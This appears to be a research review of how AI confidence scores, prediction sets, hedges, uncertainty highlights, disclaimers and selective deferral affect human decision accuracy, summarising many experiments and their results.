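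In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial that compared conformal prediction sets with fixed-length lists. Both contained the true answer at the same guaranteed rate, but only the conformal sets became longer when the model was less certain. People were significantly more accurate with the conformal sets. This supports adapting the list's length to the model's certainty in each case, but it does not show that a list is better than a single answer with a good confidence score.

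*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with the model's single best answer and with fixed-length lists, and found more mixed results. The sets led to similar or lower accuracy on easy images, but higher accuracy on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were short. A long set may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, but it gives the person little help in finding the answer.

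People may also do worse when they can choose answers outside the aid's set. In a study with 2,751 participants, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found that people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could choose any answer. Under this restriction, people don't have to decide when to trust the aid, a decision they often get wrong with confidence scores. But the restriction also guarantees an error whenever the set omits the correct answer, and a doctor could hardly accept a rule against considering a diagnosis outside the list.

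### Which tasks favour working with an aid

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, examined what distinguishes successful combinations of people and AI from unsuccessful ones. On average, combinations performed about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

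Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to these results, and neither did showing explanations. This is weaker evidence than a null result from a randomised comparison, because experiments that showed confidence also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and models. Those differences could easily hide a benefit of a few percentage points. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their models were much weaker than those in use now.

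The kind of task mattered more. Combinations performed worse on average when people had to decide among options, and did significantly better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the average gain there was not significantly different from zero. Confidence scores on predictions are used almost entirely in decision tasks.

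The other important factor was whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people by about 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by about 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a bird-identification experiment in which people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

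Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a confidence score would be of limited help to people who know little about the task. The income experiment by Behzad and colleagues fell between the bird and hotel examples. People and the model were about equally accurate alone (78% and 80%), and people who saw the model's confidence did slightly better than either.

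## Can people learn how far to trust a confidence signal?

People can learn to adjust for a misleading confidence score if they see many outcomes soon after deciding and the score is misleading in a consistent way. Few jobs meet these conditions. Designers can try to make up for the missing experience with practice sessions, warnings about error rates or a rule that people must answer before they see the aid's answer, but these measures often change how much people agree with the aid without making them right more often.

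### Learning from 50 outcomes

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an online experiment with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, a person watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. The person judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw whether that judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could beat chance only by learning how the confidence scores related to the outcomes.

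Each person saw one of four kinds of score. The simulated AI was right half the time in all four, and an ideal user could have correctly judged about 97% of its answers. The typical scores below are medians calculated from the distributions the researchers used.

| Kind of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
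|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfident and underconfident scores as well as they learned to use standard ones. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of wrong answers early on and 19% by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. People began below chance because they trusted high scores. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of them still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% of people given the other kinds of score.

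Even the standard scores were not strictly calibrated. The distributions imply that answers marked 60% were right about 96% of the time. With the overconfident AI, answers marked 70% were right about 26% of the time, and those marked 80% about 95% of the time. People therefore mainly had to find the score above which to trust the AI. In real aids, the scores for right and wrong answers can overlap much more. The labels in the vehicle experiment described earlier had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with more than 0.99 here. With scores that weak, people would learn less from each outcome about where to set the cut-off, so they would probably need far more than 50 trials.

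### How the learning model works

Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model in which each person has two changing quantities. Baseline trust (b) sets how accurate the person thinks the AI is when its stated confidence is 50%. Sensitivity (w) sets how much that belief changes as the stated confidence rises or falls. If c is the stated confidence and v is the person's belief that the answer is right, then:

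log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w · log[c / (1 − c)]

Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. A higher b means more trust at every score, and a negative w means the person treats high confidence as a sign of error.

After each outcome, the person compares it with what they expected. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The surprise is δ = g − v, and the two quantities change as follows:

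New b = b + α_b · δ

New w = w + α_w · δ · log[c / (1 − c)]

The learning rates, α_b and α_w, control how far one surprise moves each quantity. The model allows different rates after right and wrong answers.

Suppose someone using the overconfident AI starts with trust b = 0.6 and sensitivity w = 0.6, close to the estimated averages, and sees an answer marked 70%. The log term is 0.85, so the right-hand side is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.11, which corresponds to a belief of 75%. The answer turns out to be wrong, so δ = −0.75. For wrong answers from this AI, the estimated learning rates were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Trust falls to 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.25, while sensitivity falls only to 0.57. The next time this person sees a score of 70%, they will estimate a 68% chance that the answer is right.

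After right answers from the overconfident AI, trust changed at a rate of 0.29 and sensitivity at 0.55, so people mainly learned to give the score more weight. With the underconfident AI, trust changed faster after right answers (0.51, compared with 0.14 after wrong ones) and sensitivity changed faster after wrong ones (0.49, compared with 0.04). By the last trial, average trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. These averages and the final sensitivities imply that people were accepting answers marked above about 66% from the overconfident AI and above about 29% from the underconfident one. The best cut-offs were roughly 75% and 25%, respectively.

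With reversed scores, people who learned the pattern changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast after wrong answers as those who did not. The non-learners ended with a sensitivity near zero, so they no longer treated high scores as a good sign but had not started treating them as a bad one. The learning rates describe the difference between the groups but don't explain it, because the researchers estimated them from the same judgements.

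### When people can learn on the job

A pilot may find out within seconds whether a response to icing worked, but a radiologist may wait months for a follow-up scan and may never hear about patients who had no further tests. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when outcomes are late or missing. In another experiment, people noticed little when they did not see outcomes.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, the AI's confidence averaged 60% (underconfident), 70% (matching its accuracy) or 80% (overconfident). After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised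 it as underconfident. Seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the matched group, but by only about 7 points in the other two.

Errors also have to be common enough to learn from. The people in Li and Steyvers's experiment saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. Someone using an aid that is wrong 2% of the time would need about 1,250 cases to see that many, which would take about three months at 20 cases per working day.

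A learned correction can also become wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answers were right, with feedback after every bet. One group saw 60 answers with informative confidence scores. Another saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers with high confidence, then 45 more with informative scores. After the five errors, the second group bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group.

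In a further test, people who had seen five such errors largely recovered their judgement. After the fortieth trial they judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen none. But they were still less willing to act on their judgement, betting 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports similarly mixed results. Feedback generally raised trust and performance over time, but people trusted the AI less after it had misled them, and this loss of trust was associated with worse performance on the next task.

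Updating an aid can worsen people's decisions, even if the aid becomes more accurate, when the update introduces new kinds of error. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers sorted objects as defective or sound over 150 rounds. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer from the AI, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern workers could learn, such as being wrong about blue squares. Halfway through, some workers received an AI that was right 85% of the time but made new kinds of error. They did worse than workers whose AI stayed the same. An update that was also right 85% of the time but introduced no new errors improved results.

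The payoffs help explain this. Someone who knows exactly when the AI fails earns an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and could earn 3.4 cents after it. The gain over the remaining 75 rounds is 15 cents, less than the cost of accepting one new error. Users may also not notice that anything has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

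### Showing the aid's record on similar cases

Designers can also show users where an aid is weak rather than leave them to find out. In the 272-person income experiment described earlier, Behzad and colleagues found that people who saw how accurate the model had been for similar individuals did better than people working unaided. Those who saw only its overall accuracy did not do significantly better than the unaided group.

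The table shows how each kind of information changed people's odds of following the model, compared with seeing only its predictions. A value of 2 means twice the odds. A score, whether for confidence or track record, is "low" if it is below 80% and "high" if it is above 80%.

| Added information | Model right | Model wrong, low score | Model wrong, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
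| Confidence | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Stating the overall accuracy raised agreement with right and wrong predictions by about the same amount, although the increases for wrong predictions were not statistically significant. The other two kinds of information raised agreement with right predictions and lowered agreement with wrong predictions that had a low score.

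In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for doctors from this experiment. They write that the model's record on similar cases was especially valuable when the model was confident but wrong. The original results give little support for this. On those errors, people who saw the record followed the model more often than people who saw only its predictions. They followed it less often than people who saw its confidence, but that difference was not significant. The record could hardly have helped them, because the researchers had deliberately included errors on which the model had both high confidence and a good record.

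Gurney and colleagues also suggest that people learn when to trust an aid through exposure, since participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the model better. But every participant had ten practice cases and feedback after each decision, so the experiment does not show whether exposure helped, or how much.

### Telling users the error rate

Telling people how often an aid gives false alarms can steady their responses without making them more accurate. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people look for mines in sonar images with an aid that was right about 83% of the time. The aid gave false alarms on 12% of the empty images in one block and 24% in another, where fewer missed mines offset the extra false alarms. Only one of the two groups was told the false-alarm rate before each block.

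The uninformed group became more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms, while the informed group hardly changed. The informed group also trusted the aid more, but was no better at telling mines from other objects. The aid did not help much either. After some practice, people were right 84% of the time alone and 81% or 82% with the aid.

### Practice and training

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested a short training exercise with another 126 people. They told people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, then gave them ten practice photographs, with feedback on each one and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. With this training, about three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised that it was miscalibrated.

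Their decisions hardly improved. With the overconfident AI, overreliance fell by about 10 percentage points compared with the first experiment, but underreliance rose by about 7. The advice raised accuracy by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the earlier 7.2. People also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. In training, they were told whether the scores were too high or too low but not by how much, and ten outcomes gave them little evidence for estimating that.

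Training can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time and then judged new images alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw corrected probabilities, and a third saw only its classifications. Calibration improved only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, because people in that group gave fewer extreme answers. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no evidence of a difference between them.

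Practice may do harm if the aid makes too few mistakes during it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. All the radiologists started with ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much that start led them to follow wrong advice later. Still, a practice block that includes the aid's usual errors, as in the alarm experiments, is a safer introduction.

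### Requiring an answer before the advice

People who must answer before seeing the advice have to form their own view first, but they may stick to it even when it is wrong. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, comparing those who saw the AI's advice from the start with those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. The radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful.

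Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar reluctance to switch. They had 27 people solve visual puzzles and then see answers from an AI that they knew had been right about 76% of the time. People's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, still far below the AI's. For each extra point of confidence people had in their first answer, on a five-point scale, their odds of accepting a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower.

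Bad advice can still mislead people who answer before seeing it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading medical images answered before seeing any AI feedback. After seeing it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

The order in which the person and the aid give their opinions may matter less when the aid helps people compare the two. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians an AI system that showed where its diagnosis agreed with theirs and where it differed. Clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. In a trial of this size, the three-point gap is too small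 to show which order is better.

The trial also showed a problem with letting the clinician go first. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, a check of 58 cases found that the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. The AI was instructed to reason independently, but it could see what the clinician had written. Designers who require clinicians to judge first should therefore hide that judgement from the AI until it has answered. Otherwise, its agreement will not be an independent second opinion.

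## When a language model expresses doubt, do its users decide better?

Users sometimes decide better when a language model expresses doubt, but seldom because the doubt shows them which answers are wrong. It changes how often people accept the model's answers or check them elsewhere, but in most experiments it does little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The clearest gain in accuracy came from a test in which half the answers were wrong and people could search the web.

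A classifier gives one label per case, so one score can cover its whole output. A language model's answer may contain a dozen claims, only one of them doubtful, and the model can express its doubt within the answer. Users can also often look things up, which makes complementarity easier to achieve. Someone who knows no medicine may still do better than the model on a doubtful medical question by finding a reliable page.

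### How to estimate a model's doubt

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three main methods, one of which uses word probabilities. A language model builds its answer from tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each a probability, so a low probability can be a sign of doubt. But this is doubt about the next token rather than about the facts. A model may split its probability between two synonyms when either would be correct, or give a false date a probability close to 1.

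Another method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the answer is often too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations. The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. This takes more computation and misses any error that the model repeats every time.

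Poelitz and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on their puzzle task. Vague instructions made the models less accurate and less certain. Adding pieces that looked like the target raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty hardly changed. The models often shifted their belief to a single look-alike instead of spreading it across several pieces. A flag based on that uncertainty would miss many of these errors.

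### How often models hedge

Models seldom hedge unprompted, and their hedges are only weakly related to their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. The hedges separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

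These hedges would be even less useful from a more accurate model. If a model got only 5% of questions wrong but hedged at the same rates, about one hedge in ten would be on a wrong answer.

Models can also express doubt by asking a clarifying question, but they rarely do this either. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle tests, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked roughly twice as often when the AI in the original recordings had placed the wrong piece as when it had placed the right one.

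Adding hedges automatically does not solve the problem if the underlying signal is weak. A rule that hedged whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would catch 57–68% of wrong placements, but it would also hedge 41–48% of right ones. The human part of the study suggests that such false hedges can lead people to reject right placements. When the model's own uncertainty triggered a hedge on a right placement, people accepted it 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same placements without a hedge. Only 13 right placements received a hedge, so the size of that drop is uncertain. For wrong placements, acceptance was 41% with a hedge and 57% without.

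### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early large test of hedged answers, found that they could improve decisions. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer unaided. Most participants saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine but adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open the linked sources or search the web.

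One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI answers.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
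| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. The two wordings did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment is weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear".

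The gain seems to have come from people becoming warier of the AI as a whole. The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge was no sign that an answer was wrong. But the AI was right only half the time, while people without it were right 74% of the time, so almost anything that made people rely less on it was likely to help. Within the first-person group, people were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), which suggests that the effect of the hedges spilled over to unhedged answers.

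The same hedges could make decisions worse if the AI were more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was right. When it was right, people in the first-person group were correct 92.2% of the time without a hedge and 89.2% with one. When it was wrong, they were correct 43.6% of the time without a hedge and 52.0% with one. If those differences held, random first-person hedges would cause more wrong decisions than they prevented once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%.

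Web searches probably explain much of the difference between the groups. People without the AI reported drawing on their own searches for about 93% of answers, compared with 19% among people who saw unhedged AI answers. In the first-person group, the share was 23% for unhedged answers and 34% for hedged ones, so the hedges restored a little of the searching that the AI had replaced. People without the AI were also faster, taking 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1.

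The wording of the hedges had a clearer effect on how people saw the system. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use it in future than those who saw impersonal ones (2.9 versus 3.4 on a five-point scale). They were also more likely to attribute the doubt to the system's limitations, while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question.

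### Marking words, reasoning steps or whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show users which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 people, none of whom had a medical job, eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or use a search panel beside them.

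A control group saw the answers without uncertainty information. A second group saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw the least certain words shaded red.

| What the display marked | Agreement overall | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
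|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Marking words raised agreement, although a warning should lower it. The researchers suggest that the marking gave people local reassurance, perhaps because a few red words make the rest of the answer look certain.

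Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Since half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same change would raise accuracy by nearly 5 points, although people would be no better at spotting errors. The red words might therefore help users of an accurate model. The random hedges in the earlier experiment helped users of a poor one, and in both cases the benefit depends on how often the model is right, not on people using the flags to find its mistakes.

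Marking the reasoning steps, by contrast, reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the share on which they searched the web from 34.2% to 24.7%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. If so, people were replacing an outside source with more output from the model whose answer was in doubt.

The drop in searching may have come mainly on questions where a search was least needed. People with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong, about the same as the control group's overall rate, but on only 16% of those it got right. Their accuracy did not change significantly.

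The researchers give two reasons why no display improved accuracy. The model's uncertainty estimates were often too low, even for wrong answers, and the questions were so hard that checking did not always help. One participant reported carefully verifying answers on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. Many people in the control group also checked answers unprompted because they already knew language models make mistakes.

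With eight questions and 48 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an accuracy difference of a few points, and a different eight questions might have given different results. The differences between displays are also hard to interpret, because the word shading used word probabilities while the bar and the diagram used the model's own statements of confidence. People may have been responding to the level of detail, the picture or the quality of the estimates.

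### Long answers and recognised doubt

People judge an answer partly by features that are weak evidence of its accuracy, such as its length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* reports experiments in which 301 people read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, and these people overestimated the models' accuracy.

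The researchers then varied the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the explanations. People's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, but it also rose with length. For GPT-3.5, a long explanation was typically 115 words and a short one 34, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The long explanations did not help people separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the shortest responses). A hedge at the start of a long, fluent answer may therefore have less effect.

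Training on human preferences may be one reason a model's explanation sounds more certain than its internal confidence warrants, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Another possible reason is that once a model has written an answer, the words most likely to follow are those that support it.

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the two already matched. The matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, however. Without specialised knowledge, participants could recognise a doubtful answer but could not find a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the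 model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

This is a failure of complementarity, and it helps explain why web access matters so much. The medical participants in the test of hedges could search for evidence that the model's answer had missed or misread, while the participants here had only the model's answer and their own knowledge.

### Highlighting likely errors

A highlight narrows the search for an error if it marks the right place. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) describes an experiment in which 30 programmers fixed faulty AI-written code. Each did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens the AI had given low probabilities, and one with highlights on the tokens earlier programmers had changed most often.

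| Highlighted tokens | Average time (10-minute limit) | Characters added | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 149 | 38% |
| Low probability | 9.6 minutes | 122 | 30% |
| Likely to need editing | 8.6 minutes | 92 | 50% |

Both kinds of highlight covered about 200 characters, but the probability-based ones often fell on correct code, such as the word that starts a new function, and missed obvious errors that the edit-based ones caught. Programmers changed or removed about 65% of the tokens marked as likely to need editing, but only 26% of those marked as improbable. They finished significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The share of tests passed did not differ significantly, but with 30 people only a large difference would have reached significance.

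The edit-based highlights came from people who had already worked on the same three tasks, whereas a real tool would have to predict likely edits in code that nobody had yet corrected. The highlights therefore show what accurate flags could achieve, as do the hedges that Poelitz and colleagues placed with an answer key.

Highlights can also prompt people to check a single fact. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used a language-model search tool that reported a very small cargo space for a large SUV, because the figure was for the space with the rear seats up. People seldom asked a follow-up question when the number was only implausible, but they were more likely to when a colour also marked it as uncertain. However, they rated the experience lower with highlights, at 3.9 when low-confidence figures were marked and 3.7 when both high- and low-confidence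 figures were, compared with 4.2 without highlights.

### Giving users something to check

A more specific answer can reveal an error without any expression of doubt. In the puzzle study, the AI often repeated the person's vague description instead of describing the piece it had chosen. People who read those original messages accepted 78.3% of wrong placements and 79.0% of right ones, so they could not tell the two apart. When Poelitz and colleagues added a precise description of the chosen piece, acceptance of wrong placements fell by 21 percentage points, while acceptance of right ones hardly changed. The AI sounded as confident as before, but people did better because they could compare the description with the piece they had asked for.

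Explanations and sources may help in the same way as expressions of doubt, but only if they expose problems with the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Source citations and inconsistencies within the wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance.

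A model could also explain why it is uncertain, for example by pointing to two sources that disagree. Unlike a percentage, this would tell the user where to look. One participant in the medical study complained that they did not understand how the AI had worked out its certainty. But Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its output. A plausible but false reason for doubt could lead the user to check the wrong claim.

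### Standing warnings

Many chatbots always display a notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice is the same for every answer, it can make people more careful but cannot help them identify which answers need the most care.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a standing disclaimer with highlighted words in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good. The disclaimer reminded them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. The highlights marked low-probability words in red or pink. Another group saw advice that implied the answer without stating it.

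The table shows what people did on the logic questions when their first answer differed from the advice.

| Added to the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 44% |
| Standing disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |

The highlights made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more right advice, but that change was not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. This suggests that a short reminder can be more useful than a detailed but poor signal.

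The evidence for the disclaimer is weak, however. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.04) and was one of several comparisons. It did not appear in the bean-counting task, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in either task. People who saw highlights also took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had done so correctly.

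Bo and colleagues showed participants a disclaimer for only a few minutes, and they doubt that it would keep working over time, because people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. The ratings in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) fit this concern, but they are probably a poor measure of how disclaimers affect behaviour, because even participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence. Their average rating was 3.12, compared with 3.11 among participants who saw a disclaimer in a banner above AI-generated information. The comments are more informative, with some participants taking the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

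## What happens when the aid withholds its answer and says so?

Withholding a wrong answer stops people from copying it, but people who know that an aid has withheld its answer do not always decide as they would have alone. In experiments with images, a deferral message made people slightly more accurate or made no clear difference. In an experiment with clinicians, withholding harmful predictions prevented needless treatment, but the clinicians failed to give needed treatment more often than they did with no aid.

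### How selective prediction works

In selective prediction, an aid answers a case only if the model's confidence score meets a threshold set by the designer. Otherwise, it defers to a person. The share of cases the aid answers is called its coverage. At 90% coverage, a person decides the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence scores.

In some of these systems, the model's answer is final unless the model defers, and people see only the deferred cases. In others, a person decides every case but sees no prediction for some of them.

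Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system of the first kind for camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife but often go off when no animal is there. The model scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal, and the system deferred when the score fell between two limits. The researchers tried many pairs of limits and chose one that balanced accuracy with human effort, which deferred about 1% of images. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. They estimated that reviewers would need at most 3 hours a month, compared with 302 hours to check every image.

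The team accuracy formula described earlier gives the expected accuracy of such a system when people decide every deferred case and no others. It requires people's accuracy on the deferred cases, which researchers usually estimate from past decisions that people made without AI on cases the rule would defer. This assumes that people who know the aid has deferred decide as they would with no aid. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration* that most work on such rules had relied on this assumption, using either recorded or simulated decisions.

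### Camera-trap images with four messages

Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption with 198 online participants and 80 deferred images. They chose the images so that half contained an animal and the model was right about half. Each person judged 20 images with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
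|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% right | About 57% right |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% right | About 59% right |

(The figures in the last column are calculated from the reported averages.)

People did best when they saw only the deferral notice, and they did significantly better with it than with no message. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average.

The prediction did harm because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same images. Without seeing a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images the model classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Most people already agreed with the model's correct predictions, so showing these changed few answers. People were easier to mislead on the images the model got wrong, where they were guessing. They also followed the model more when they were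 less sure of themselves.

On images with no deferral notice, showing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, when the model was wrong. At those rates, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right on more than about 63% of deferred images. It was right on 57.7% of all the images the rule deferred, so hiding its predictions made sense. A rule that also deferred answers with an 80% chance of being right would hide much more useful advice.

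The experiment does not fully test whether people behave as if unaided, because nobody worked without the AI. Participants had practised with it and saw its messages on other images, so the deferral notice may have stood out by contrast. In a working system of this kind, reviewers see only deferred images, so the notice would never change and they might learn to ignore it, as people may with disclaimers that are always there.

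The gain would also be small overall. With 1% of images deferred, a message that made reviewers 3.5 percentage points more accurate on those would lead them to classify about 35 more images correctly in every 100,000.

### Choosing the cases or announcing the deferral?

Hemmer and colleagues separated the effect of the notice from the effect of getting different cases. They asked 196 people to label 20 distorted photographs each. One group knew that an AI had left its photographs to people. A second group received photographs chosen the same way, but the researchers did not mention the AI. A third group received a random selection.

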